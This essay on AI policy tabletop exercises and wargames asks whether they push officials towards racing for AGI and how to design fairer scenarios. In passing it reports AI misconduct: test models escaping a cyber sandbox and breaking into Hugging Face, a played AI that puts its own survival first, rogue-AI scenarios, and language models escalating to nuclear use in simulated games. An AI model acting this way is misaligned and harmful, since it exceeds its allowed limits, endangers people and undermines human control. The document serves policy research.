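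Facilitators can also add urgency. A TIME reporter watched a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The US team blocked all chip exports to China within an hour. Later, in a turn when human-level AI was within reach, no team spent anything on safety research. The moderator, Gruetzemacher, told the players that catastrophe was now a matter of time, but that they might stand a chance if they worked together. The teams kept racing, and in the scenario an AI killed everyone. Gruetzemacher wanted players to leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong".

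The facilitator's advice was acceptable as teaching, since it was open and consistent with the game's aims, but it is a problem for research because he was recommending an answer while also ruling on the results. Players ignored the advice, which at least suggests that he wasn't the reason they raced. When the purpose is research, the facilitator should save such comments for the debrief. The debrief is worth keeping anyway, because in the early games it was also when players learned what had been secret and recorded any rulings they disagreed with.

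### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project is a non-profit best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. Players in its tabletop exercise act out this scenario, starting partway through. Its *About Us* page reports more than 30 runs, with players including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing in one of these runs with about a dozen people around a table.

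| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Length and size | About 4 hours, usually 4 to 12 players | 4 hours, 8 to 14 players |
| Start | Close to the present | April 2027, with the race under way |
| One round | Two years | A few months, played in 30 minutes |
| Pace of AI | Depends on research and the technology tree | Follows *AI 2027* |
| The AI itself | A roll at the end decides whether it is safe | A player acts as the AI, and dice set its values |

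When the game starts, a US company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and China has stolen a copy. Players take roles such as the US President or chief of staff, and in Adler's session one person represented everyone working on AI safety. Adler played the AI, whose character was determined by dice. It was not evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good.

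Having a player act as the AI is better than relying on a single dice roll at the end, because the other players have to deal with a system that has plans and can mislead them, and they can't be sure what it wants. As Adler points out, though, no human can plan like a superintelligence. If dice decide the AI's values and most rolls produce bad ones, most groups will face an AI with bad values, and that would reflect the organisers' beliefs about AI. The organisers should tell players the odds, at least afterwards.

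The organisers report that most runs end with superintelligence, and that the AI sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes does not. They say cyberattacks always occur, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few runs have escalated to a world war, but they do not give counts. The cyberattacks are to be expected, because the exercise opens with a successful theft by hackers.

They start in April 2027 because it is the last point in their scenario that feels close to a robust prediction. They think it unlikely that governments would intervene strongly before then, or that any company's security could keep China out. Both judgements may be right, but players cannot test them because they are built into the opening briefing. For example, the game starts too late for an official to try out a good idea for protecting AI models from theft.

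The AI Futures Project, which runs the exercise, says in a footnote to *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that it is useful because it produces scenarios "roughly in equilibrium", meaning that no major actor is overlooking an obvious way to serve its own interests. A live opponent helps with this, because a person playing China will consider cheating on a treaty, a possibility that someone writing alone can easily forget. But players have half an hour to think and pursue goals the organisers assigned, so the equilibrium is only as realistic as those goals. One reader objected that real leaders often act on ego or whim.

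The same essay warns that writing out a scenario can make its authors overconfident in it, and this applies to organisers too. More than a dozen exercises informed *AI 2027*, which now provides the starting point and pace for new exercises. Tabletop exercises then helped inform the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a policy plan that would delay superintelligence until 2040. A session that plays out much as *AI 2027* describes is therefore not independent support for either document.

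The exercise, like Intelligence Rising, moves faster than its organisers now expect real events to move. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that real events were moving about 65 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, gave mid-2028 as his median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers, and his colleague Eli Lifland gave mid-2030. Both dates are later than the exercise's starting date, though each is more than a year earlier than in the previous update. The simplest remedy is to remove the calendar date from the briefing and call the start "month zero", so that players can practise responding to a takeoff without absorbing a forecast of when it will happen.

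Other groups have started to adapt the exercise. Sentient Futures ran it once unchanged to learn how it worked, then rewrote it to be about the future of animal welfare. Its version has roles for farming companies and advocates, and runs four rounds in three hours. A ministry could also adapt the exercise by starting it a year earlier, so that players have a chance to prevent the theft, and by adding a role for its own government.

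## Whether exercises make officials keener on faster or military AI

The forum commenter who feared that officers would "become excited by capabilities" did not explain how a few hours of play could have that effect. It would take five steps:

1. The exercise makes powerful AI seem near.
2. The official comes to see it as a strategic asset, something that gives a country power over others.
3. A rival appears to be close to getting it.
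4. Building or deploying AI faster is one of the available answers.
5. The official still prefers that answer after the session ends.

If any of these steps usually fails, there is less reason to worry than it first seems. As an invented example, suppose each step works on 70 per cent of the officials who have taken the previous ones. Only about 17 in every 100 officials would then come out keener, though that could still matter if one of them runs a defence ministry. Officials who already believe that AGI is near and valuable, and that China almost has it, have only the last two steps to take. At the same rate, about half of them would come out keener.

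### How near and how valuable AI seems

RAND's format makes AI seem near by design, since it sets each crisis 12 to 18 months ahead. In the Two Moonshots scenario, China pursues AGI and a US company then claims to have it. Players receive intelligence reports that China intends to finish within a year. But Predd and colleagues report that players saw a need to judge whether the technical claims behind China's timetable and the company's announcement were true, and wanted the government to be able to follow frontier AI at home and abroad.

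Officials can also get the impression that AGI is near without attending an exercise. Participants in the Capitol roundtable noted that expert forecasts of the time to AGI had shortened, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage forecast that by 2027 AI would be capable of most economically valuable work done on a computer.

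People who think AGI is near disagree about how fast to develop it. Brundage wants more caution because it is near. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo from a US think tank to the President, recommends "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project so that the United States can reach AGI before China.

Some officials already see AGI as a strategic asset. TIME reported that they expected it to greatly strengthen surveillance, military research and cyber offence. The magazine added that the first country to get AGI might find a way to disable an adversary's nuclear arsenal.

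James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Brundage, disputes that last possibility. He argues that AGI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike reliable, because nobody could test such a complex attack in advance and the defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably or disconnect systems from networks. An exercise briefing that presents the disarming strike as established would make AI look more valuable than the evidence supports. Including Fearon's objection in the briefing would let players debate it.

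Scenarios about AI's dangers may not make it look less attractive. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, which differed in how lethal they were and how much control people kept. Support for these uses was higher among respondents who thought AI beneficial. It also tended to be higher among those who saw greater risks in AI, which the researchers had not predicted.

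This may be because people who think AI is dangerous also think it is powerful, and want their own side to have it. The survey covered the public rather than officials and found only an association, so it doesn't show that frightening people makes them favour military AI. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a frightening exercise will necessarily make officials more cautious.

### A rival close behind, and the story of a race

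An exercise can change what officials believe about how advanced a rival's AI is. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. A government that wrongly thinks a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon may attack to prevent it. So of the five steps, the belief that a rival is close could do the most damage if it is false.

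Organisers can create that belief with one line of the scenario. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran its war game for members of two congressional committees. CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026), the public notice of the event, states that the game would examine the consequences for homeland security if China obtained AI as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic model. It is sensible to rehearse this contingency, but a member who spends a session acting on it may later find it hard to separate the premise from what intelligence agencies have reported.

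The same events can also support different conclusions. CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an analysis of AI and cyber strategy, begins with two events from July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that models in a cyber test had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, an online AI community, to complete their task. A day later, Xi Jinping presented Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order, which CSIS interprets as China declaring that it means to dominate the United States in the AI race. But the models that broke in were American, so the first event could equally be a reason for American developers to slow down. CSIS itself uses the language of a race, but its immediate conclusion is a more modest call to strengthen US cyber defences.

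Researchers have long criticised talk of an AI race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI, drew on work by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh that identified risks in such talk as well as in an actual race. The review argued that constant comparison between China, the United States and Europe makes fear of inferiority a motive for developing AI, and that the race, whether real or only a narrative, makes precautions, cooperation and dialogue less likely.

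Later critics accept that the rivalry is real but dispute what people conclude from it. The Capitol panellists said US strategy had to take account of China, but cautioned against describing the competition as a simple or symmetric race. Brundage argues that competition is already leading AI companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will grow as AI improves. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) consider an all-out race a serious danger to the United States itself, especially when states expect the winner's advantage to be overwhelming and lasting. They propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, to deter conflict without disrupting US progress.

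Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view in her essay, arguing that the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. A faster and more transparent race could be safer because each side would know better what to expect. If Kreps is right, an official who leaves an exercise wanting faster development may have reached a defensible conclusion.

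The argument depends on transparency, though, so an official who wants to go faster in secret can't rely on it. The collection's editors also question whether competitors would remain open with one another.

RAND helped commission the collection, and two of the collection's editors, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, work on AGI at RAND. Predd also led the Two Moonshots report. So the people who run the exercises know the case against racing, and could easily give players one page arguing for racing and one page arguing against it.

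### When speeding up is an available answer

Two Moonshots provides the best evidence for the worry that exercises make officials keener on faster AI. Players debated what was holding AI companies back, and often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also identified ways to give AI laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. All of these measures would help build more powerful AI sooner.

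But the scenario makes players consider this kind of help, because in turn two an American company requests direct government support. If the company had asked for help testing its system, players would probably have talked more about testing. They also wanted ways to assess AGI claims quickly and a framework for working with AI companies, neither of which would necessarily speed up AI development. Girven's account of the same six runs emphasises these needs, along with analysing threats fast and acting at short notice, and does not mention investment or energy rules. That account alone gives little reason to suspect that players were keen to advance AI capabilities.

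Players also disagreed about direction, depending on whether they worried more about China or about unsafe AI. As Predd and colleagues describe the scenario, the AI doesn't cause an accident or escape control in either turn, so players who put safety first probably brought that concern with them. The script did little to support the concern, though it didn't suppress it.

RAND published a mathematical model of the AGI race in which a state decides whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks. A scenario can influence either side of that calculation. Two Moonshots makes being first seem urgent but leaves players to imagine most of the technology's dangers, so it probably makes at least some of them keener on speed. Adding a credible report of a safety failure at the American company would also raise the perceived risk.

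Viral Uplift is a useful comparison because it also contains a race. An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups then rush to acquire similar weapons. Players most wanted biological surveillance and early warning. Shenk and colleagues also list monitoring the spread of such weapons and expanding intelligence and counterintelligence. The main requests do not include an American programme to build biological weapons faster.

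The likely reason is that the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and later joined the treaty that bans them, so building more was not an acceptable option. No such rule covers AGI. The two scenarios differ in many other ways, including the number of people who die, so the comparison can't prove that the available options caused the different responses. But it does show that players can face a race without asking for their own side to speed up.

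Viral Uplift also prompted arguments about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, and about how to balance security against scientific and commercial progress. Players disagreed on whether AI fundamentally changed biological threats or merely made existing ones worse. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the report, they doubted that anyone could contain advanced AI capabilities and preferred resilience, for example through more medical countermeasures. Someone can expect powerful AI to spread anyway without wanting it sooner.

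There is less evidence about military AI. The Two Moonshots requests concern development. However, players' views of the advantage of being first affected how seriously they considered measures that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Some players in Robot Insurgency, RAND's cyberattack scenario, wanted to use AI to defend against AI. A report Girven promised on Cyber Surprise, another scenario in the series, may provide more evidence about military uses.

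### Whether the preference lasts

Representative McCaul gave the fullest public expression of the conclusion that critics fear. In a statement after the CSIS war game, he called for "a decisive American lead in the AI race" and for using AI to defend the systems Americans rely on. He added that the risks of falling behind were too great, and described the game as a chance to consider cyber "as a frontline domain of kinetic warfare". The statement was published in the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). The game's scenario opens in the summer of 2027 with a huge Chinese military exercise around Taiwan.

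All five steps seem to be present, but the statement is poor evidence that the game caused the view. McCaul mentioned that "extensive briefings from the private sector" came before the game, and these could have had the same effect. The statement also comes from only one member, and the committee published it three days after the event, too soon to show whether the preference lasted. The game took place behind closed doors, so outsiders cannot check whether other members disagreed or whether the organisers offered a different answer.

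The record of one of the two committees is another reason for doubt. In 2023 the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party played out an invasion of Taiwan with a Washington think tank, according to the South China Morning Post's *US war game on Taiwan shows need for 'decisive action'*. The game indicated that the United States needed to produce more long-range missiles and could not resupply Taiwan once fighting began. The chair concluded that the United States should arm the island "to the teeth". This game and the one about AI both ended with a call for more of the technology in the scenario. Members who join a committee on competition with China may well take that lesson from any game in which China attacks.

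None of RAND's after-action reports establishes how long players' preferences last. The reports describe what players said during the exercise, sometimes within minutes of a frightening briefing. A player who recommended emergency investment might have changed their mind by the next morning, or might have gone back to the office and started drafting a budget request.

### Do requests simply follow the threat?

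Putting the scenarios side by side makes it easier to see how closely players' requests match the problems they faced.

| Exercise | Threat shown | Main requests or reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots, 6 runs (Predd and colleagues) | China plans to reach AGI within a year, and a US company claims to have it and asks for help | Investment, looser energy rules, more data for AI companies, ways to check claims about AGI |
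| Robot Insurgency, 4 runs (Smith and colleagues) | A deadly cyberattack turns out to be the work of rogue AI | Tracing attackers, shutting down machines, backup systems, a channel to China |
| Viral Uplift, 10 runs (Shenk and colleagues) | An AI-generated virus causes a pandemic, and others seek similar weapons | Biological surveillance, early warning, monitoring the spread of weapons, more intelligence |
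| Economic disruption, 26 games (Sytsma and colleagues) | AGI disrupts the economy and society | A warning that job losses could overwhelm safety nets |
| European sessions, 3 runs (Shamir and colleagues) | Criminals exploit a state-backed AI model, and then an open-weight rival appears | Agreed crisis thresholds, independent testing, reviews of cyber defences |
| Congressional war game, 1 run (CSIS) | Chinese pressure on Taiwan and AI-enabled cyberattacks on the United States | One member's call for a decisive US lead in AI and for AI in defence |

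Players' requests closely match the threat in the scenario. Players who face a pandemic ask for biological surveillance, and players who face an American company in need of support discuss supporting it. Nothing in the table suggests that exercises about advanced AI make officials want more advanced AI regardless of the scenario.

The economic games are the strongest counterexample. Sytsma and colleagues combine two kinds of scenario, one about an economic crisis and one for business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers very quickly. RAND's main conclusion is that the disruption could outpace every tool the government currently has. Someone who takes that seriously has reason to want AI to arrive more slowly, or at least to want better support for workers first.

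This warning deserves the same scepticism as the requests in Two Moonshots. The games model AGI that causes profound economic disruption, so players were bound to discuss disruption. It would be more informative to know which tools players thought would fail first, and whether any existing programme coped well.

Written analysis can lead to the same requests. In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) give governments questions to help them decide how to respond to AI-enabled cyberattacks. They recommend more AI expertise in government, more resilient critical infrastructure and the responsible use of AI in cyber defence, much as players in the cyber exercises did. They also recommend continuing to run wargames. All three are RAND researchers, so shared habits of thought may explain some of the overlap. Still, the overlap suggests that many of these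 requests come from the problem itself, and that acting out the problem with colleagues may add less than critics fear or organisers hope.

The Two Moonshots script largely determined the subject of players' advice, but their own beliefs did more than the script to determine the direction they recommended.

Whoever chooses the scenario therefore has much influence over what officials will ask for. Of the 46 sessions in RAND's four after-action reports listed above, only six centred on a race to AGI. An official in one of those 46 sessions probably rehearsed an economic crisis or a pandemic instead. However, RAND has run many more sessions than these reports cover, and a defence ministry that books a single exercise is likely to choose the one about China. Organisers could make this selection visible by publishing how many sessions of each scenario they have run, and for which offices.

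### Why the reports cannot settle the question

The after-action reports were not designed to detect whether players changed their minds. The procedure that Smith and colleagues set out does not include asking players, before or after the session, what they think about the pace of AI development. Girven describes the series as a way to learn how people reason under uncertainty and where experts agree or diverge, which does not require measuring attitudes.

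An after-action report that says players "often advocated" acceleration doesn't show whether the exercise changed their views. If seven of 12 players recommended faster development, the same seven may have favoured it when they arrived, in which case the exercise had no effect. If only two had favoured it at first, the exercise made the group keener, and if ten had, it made the group more cautious.

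In a role-play exercise, a player who represents the Department of Commerce is supposed to speak for its interests, and may recommend helping an American company even if they would privately oppose doing so. Players may also depart from their roles, so a reader cannot tell whether a recommendation came from the role or from the person.

Who attends also matters. RAND invited some of its guests because of their interest in AI, so the group may have arrived keener on AI, or more alarmed by it, than their colleagues.

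Asking the same officials again six months later would not solve the problem on its own. AI has improved quickly since 2025, and officials have been reading about it and talking to companies, so someone who has become keener might have done so without playing a game. Isolating the effect of the exercise requires a comparable group that does not take part, as in controlled studies researchers have run on other subjects.

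Until somebody does this for AI exercises, claims that they are harmless have no better support than claims that they are dangerous. Nobody has shown an exercise to cause enthusiasm for AI, but only because nobody has properly looked, so organisers have little basis for reassuring sponsors.

### The case for running them anyway

Exercises can give officials reasons for caution that they would not find in a briefing on American competitiveness. Players in all four Robot Insurgency runs concluded that they would need China's cooperation against a rogue AI. In Intelligence Rising, a government that is falling behind sometimes launches a military attack on the leading team, a result that Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) highlighted for general readers. A player who has been attacked this way has reason to fear a race as well as to win it. No published count shows whether the cautious lesson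 or the competitive one is more common.

Defenders can also point out that enthusiasm for faster AI has other sources, and that an exercise can hardly be responsible for views its participants already held. The think tank's memo urged moonshots in January 2025, nine months before RAND published its first report on these exercises. RAND's own experts have advocated military experimentation too. Mitre's written testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), called for giving AI to operators who could try it out and, in the same passage, for plans in case humans lost control of AI or China got ahead.

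This defence is partly right. Officials who are already enthusiastic have little room to become keener but could become much more cautious, so they may be the audience for which an exercise is most worthwhile. But an exercise can also help them act on their enthusiasm. An official may arrive with only a vague wish for American leadership and, after two hours of discussing bottlenecks, leave with a specific plan to change energy rules and open up classified data, and with colleagues who support it.

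The most persuasive argument for exercises is that officials would otherwise hear about AI largely from companies that want to sell it and from people whose work is to warn about China. McCaul's private-sector briefings came before the war game and would presumably have happened without it. If an official spends 20 hours a year in such briefings, a two-hour exercise that includes a sceptic may be one of the few times anyone challenges what the official heard there.

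That argument depends on the exercise offering something the briefings don't. A session that repeats a company's claims about how close China is, and then has officials consider how much support the company needs, adds a research institute's authority to a sales pitch. Officials can discount what a vendor tells them because they know it has something to sell, but they may not think to discount the same claims in a scenario.

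## Choosing roles, options and rulings that do not favour one answer

An exercise with a fair briefing can still favour one answer if most of the players represent defence, if the list of options is lopsided, or if the referee prefers a particular outcome. Organisers have few experiments to guide these choices and rely mostly on practitioners' advice. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) cites a study he co-wrote in which 16 crisis-exercise practitioners reached consensus on 29 of 40 features of an exercise. They put clear objectives, facilitation and debriefing first, and did not endorse realism as essential. An organiser with a small budget should therefore pay for a good facilitator before mock news broadcasts.

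### Who has a seat

RAND's security exercises put players on a national security committee, so they consider even a loan for power stations as a security question. Shamir and colleagues instead had players act as a cabinet, which can include finance and other civilian departments.

An exercise about AGI also needs someone from a government AI safety institute to tell the group whether anyone can test a company's claims and how long that would take. A civil-society adviser can ask who an emergency measure would harm, a question that a group of security officials may not raise.

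The argument for mixed seats draws on research into real decisions. In War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames*, Thomas Nagle, a retired US Army strategist, uses an influential economic model and studies of how presidents end wars to argue that a leader who consults one biased adviser will probably adopt that adviser's bias. Several biased advisers can improve the decision if their biases differ, they argue in front of the leader, and they return to the disputed points later. Only practitioners' judgement supports the claim that an extra finance seat changes an AI exercise's recommendations.

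Every added role leaves the other players less time to speak, and a civil-society adviser would rarely attend a real crisis committee. One compromise is to bring that adviser in for ten minutes as an invited expert. Each role also needs some power, because players soon stop listening to a colleague who can only object. For example, the safety institute might control the only available test, while the finance ministry controls the money.

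Role cards should list responsibilities and leave the goals to the player. If the defence secretary's card reads "keep America ahead", the organiser has already chosen that player's answer.

### What the rival wants

The clearest sign that players' goals affect the outcome comes from a wargame with AI players. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a crisis between two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. When both sides set their own agendas, they avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one side, Red, extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. Finally, they gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

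Each version was run only a few times, and human officials may not respond to an assigned goal as language models do. Still, an organiser who writes "China seeks permanent dominance" into a briefing should expect that sentence to strongly influence participants' decisions.

A space-policy exercise illustrates the risk with human participants. In *Reacting to Major Space Events on the Moon and in Cislunar Space*, run by the US think tank AFPC, participants worked through six scenarios with daunting headlines, in which near-term developments could give China a clear strategic advantage. They concluded that the United States had to invest in certain areas to avoid those headlines. They may have been right, but the scenarios already assumed China's success, which made investment the obvious answer.

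A fairer briefing gives several accounts of what the rival might want, with some evidence for each. In one of them, the rival should be willing to accept limits. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Organisers don't have to agree, but their script should leave open the possibility that this is right, and equally that the rival signs an agreement and cheats.

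If a scenario leaves the rival's aims unclear, a group can spend half the session guessing at them. An exercise meant to practise a known contingency, such as a confirmed attack, works better when the rival has one clear motive.

### Which options, and in what order

A list of options saves time, but players can infer from it which answers the organiser considers respectable. The simplest precaution is to ask players for their aims before showing them the list. In the wargame in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), players described their desired end state before choosing orders for dealing with Chinese ships. After stating their aims, players can spend ten minutes proposing their own actions before they see the printed options.

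Offering the same number of options on each side helps only if the options are equally good. An organiser who wants a race can pair a detailed investment plan with a vague suggestion to "consider a pause". People who favour an approach should therefore write the options for it. All options should be the same length and include one sentence on the main benefit and one on the main risk. This may take a few days of emails.

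Organisers also need to check whose AI development each option would slow. Tighter chip controls slow China's and help the United States keep a lead, so they belong with the options that favour speed. If organisers count them as restraint, the list can look balanced even when every option on it supports racing.

The order of the options is easier to deal with. Survey researchers have long known that the order of a list affects what people choose, and shuffling option cards takes little effort. The facilitator should also say that the group may decide to wait. League and Dawson warn that games give players a strong bias towards action, and officials who have set aside two hours for a crisis exercise will probably want to act.

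Finally, each option needs a fair chance of working. Epstein proposes, but did not test, showing before any run that players can reach the alternative outcome. Options are especially likely to lack a fair chance in a tabletop exercise with a fixed script. If a group chooses to negotiate in turn one and the script makes turn two worse regardless, players may conclude that negotiation failed. The expert should explain that their choice had no effect on the script. In a wargame, a colleague can play the cautious strategy through once beforehand to see whether the rules ever reward it.

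### How the facilitator asks

Nagle recommends asking open questions rather than whether a particular idea works, because open questions bring out more perspectives. He also warns that the framing of an issue has much more effect when time is short, so wording is especially important in a two-hour exercise.

An organiser can easily build an answer into the question that the whole exercise addresses. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommends using a scenario exercise to examine when and how the US government might intervene to prevent China from building AGI. That is a legitimate question, but players who are asked it will produce ways of stopping China. They would probably give little attention to diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI, which CNAS also recommends.

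These invented examples show how small changes can open up a discussion.

| Question that favours an answer | More open question |
|---|---|
| How do we get to AGI before China? | What outcome do we want, and what would we accept? |
| Can we afford to wait? | What would we lose by waiting a month, and what by acting today? |
| Can we trust this offer? | What would we need to see before relying on this offer? |
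| What help does the company need? | What should the government do about the company's claim? |

RAND's facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, which keeps the meeting moving but means that the person chairing it also plays a senior official. The facilitator should therefore read the main questions from a sheet, call on junior players first and hold back personal views until afterwards. This can sound stilted, and the facilitator will sometimes need to depart from the sheet to follow up a surprising answer. The note-taker can record those departures so that readers can see what prompted each discussion.

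### Who decides the results

Adjudication matters most in wargames, where a ruling on one move affects the moves that follow. According to Epstein, Downes-Martin regards the adjudicator as the dominant player. He wants organisers to analyse adjudicators' behaviour just as they analyse the players'.

Under free adjudication, a wargame's referee decides results by professional judgement. Wargamers can limit this freedom in several ways. Under rigid adjudication, rules and data determine the result. Under semi-rigid adjudication, the referee starts with the result the rules give and can modify or overrule it. A panel can also estimate the odds of success. The wargamer Mouat has everyone reveal their estimates at the same time and, in small groups, uses the median.

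Epstein compared these methods on 378 player actions from nine games about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, using AI referees and keeping the dice rolls fixed. In one case, a player claimed a 60 per cent chance of success and rolled a 10. Under the rulebook, the player needed a 9 and had 2 added to the roll for their arguments, so the action succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro set the target freely, the player needed a 12 and had nothing added, so the action failed.

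When Epstein ran the same referees again, they changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes under semi-rigid adjudication and 14 to 16 per cent under free adjudication. Human referees may vary more or less than this. The experiment measured only consistency, so it does not show whether the referees were fair.

The overall success rate can hide a bias in the rulings. A panel of four AI models changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the number of successes rose by only 8. If the 24 had all been attempts to speed up AI and the 16 had all been attempts to restrain it, anyone checking only the overall rate would have noticed almost nothing. Organisers should therefore count successes separately for each kind of policy.

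Semi-rigid adjudication is the best default for an AI race game, and referees should write down their reason each time they depart from the rules. It is slower than free judgement, and the rules may not cover an original move. A panel whose members disagree about AI should make the few rulings that decide the ending, such as whether a treaty holds, even though this takes a few minutes longer. The panel shouldn't treat agreement among its members as proof that a ruling is sound, because in Epstein's test the spread of panellists' estimates did not indicate which rulings were fragile.

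The report should also state how many rulings support each conclusion. One published finding from the Hugging Face exercise depended on 15 rulings, and it appeared more or less often each time the exercise was re-run.

### Recording dissent and running the debrief

People in hierarchical organisations usually try to agree before advising a superior, which removes information the superior could have used. Nagle wants organisers to record every disagreement that debate did not resolve, and to hold an objection phase in which teams must criticise one another's moves.

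In a tabletop exercise, players can spend three minutes writing down their own recommendation and main reason before the group settles on a joint recommendation. The after-action report can then record individual views as well as the group's recommendation, for example that seven players favoured funding the company, three wanted to test its system first and two wanted talks, with the reasons for each.

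Asking officials to write down their answers may make them less frank. PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), a teaching resource from the Hoover Institution, notes that organisations have leaked game results when it helped their cause. Using sheets with numbers instead of names makes answers harder to trace, but in a group of 12 someone may still recognise a colleague's argument.

The debrief gives players a chance to step out of their roles and question the exercise itself. Useful questions include:

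- What would you recommend as yourself, and does it differ from what you said in your role?
- Which fact in the briefing, if it were false, would change your advice?
- Which option was missing?
- Which result or ruling did you find hard to believe?

The expert should then list the main facts that the writers invented and explain why they chose them. This takes about 20 minutes. Together with ten minutes on players' own proposals and three on written recommendations, it uses more than a quarter of a two-hour exercise, so an organiser who can't extend the session should simplify turn two. The practitioners in Epstein's study agreed that debriefing is important, but that does not show that a debrief undoes the effects of a slanted session.

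### Two Moonshots, rewritten

The two versions below of RAND's Two Moonshots scenario show how to combine these choices. Version A follows the outline that Predd and colleagues published. Version B uses the same crisis but makes China's intentions uncertain, adds an offer of verification and balances the options.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| China's programme | $200 billion, aiming for AGI within 12 months | Same |
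| Turn two | A leading US company claims to have reached AGI and asks for direct government support | Same |
| Seats, expert, questions and timing | Set by the organiser | Same |
| China's wider aims | Not discussed in the briefing | Three explanations, with evidence for each |
| Verification | No offer | China proposes mutual inspections |
| Options | Nine, as the organiser's staff would ordinarily write them | Three each to speed up, slow down and negotiate |

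The expert could open Version B with this briefing:

> China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Our agencies disagree about why, and none is confident. Some analysts point to the army's role in the programme and think China wants lasting military superiority. Others point to internal speeches about American export controls and think it fears being shut out. A third group notes that most of the money goes to civilian industry and thinks the main aim is growth. China has also proposed that each country inspect the other's largest AI data centres and limit new training runs while talks continue. Our experts believe inspectors could count chips and measure power use, but could miss a hidden site. The offer may be sincere or a way to gain time.

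In turn two, the expert reads the same announcement about the US company as in Version A and adds only that China's offer is still open. Players in both versions learn that nobody outside the company has tested its claim.

The arms control offer has to be credible enough for players to discuss. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. But players in the Intelligence Rising games usually broke treaties meant to slow or share AI, so the briefing should also include the hidden site. Before the session, one supporter and one sceptic of arms control should each edit the paragraph about the offer until both can accept it.

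Players in Version B receive these nine options on shuffled cards:

| Speed up | Slow down | Negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| Lend the company money for data centres and power | Hold back its new system until government testers have examined it | Send technical experts to discuss China's inspection offer |
| Give US laboratories access to classified data | Require a licence for AI research that runs mostly without people | Propose that both countries announce large training runs in advance |
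| Tighten controls on chip exports to China | Cap the computing power US companies may use in one training run | Agree a common proposal with allies and take it to China |

Players can combine options. For example, a group might lend the company money on condition that testers examine its system first, or tighten chip controls to gain leverage in talks. The report should record these combinations, because listing each group under a single option would make players look more divided than they were.

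The organiser assigns groups to a version at random. Earlier games have also changed one fact and kept the rest the same. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games in early 2023 in which experienced national security professionals had different amounts of information about a rival's use of AI. In *Human vs. Machine*, some players learned that an AI system had assessed threats with 70 to 85 per cent accuracy in tests, and others that it had achieved 95 to 99 per cent.

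Version B changes three things at once, so a comparison with Version A shows only their combined effect. Fully separating their effects would take eight versions. Running each version with two groups of 12 would require 16 sessions and 192 players, which few ministries could manage.

A cheaper plan is to start with a third version that combines Version A's briefing with Version B's options. If advice changes when only the options change, the options are influencing players, since they have learned nothing new about China. A change in advice after China makes an offer is not by itself a sign of bias, because players may be responding sensibly to a new fact.

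Version B is not perfectly neutral either, because the 12-month deadline and the company's request still push players towards speed, and the offer pushes them towards talks. But a player who recommends a race in Version B has at least considered a serious alternative, so the recommendation is more informative than the same advice in Version A.

### Language models as players and referees

Running all those versions would be much easier with language models in place of officials. Military and intelligence organisations are already trying models in several roles. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), in the CIA's journal, describes a game in April 2025 that paired six human players with AI agents. Some US Army War College seminars have used models to speed up adjudication (War Room, 2026). NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* describes a trial of models as referees, players'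 assistants, independent factions and scenario writers.

The best-known results from games played by AI models are alarming. Stanford HAI reported in 2024 that all five models in a simulation escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases to nuclear war. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London played three newer models against one another. According to Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent.

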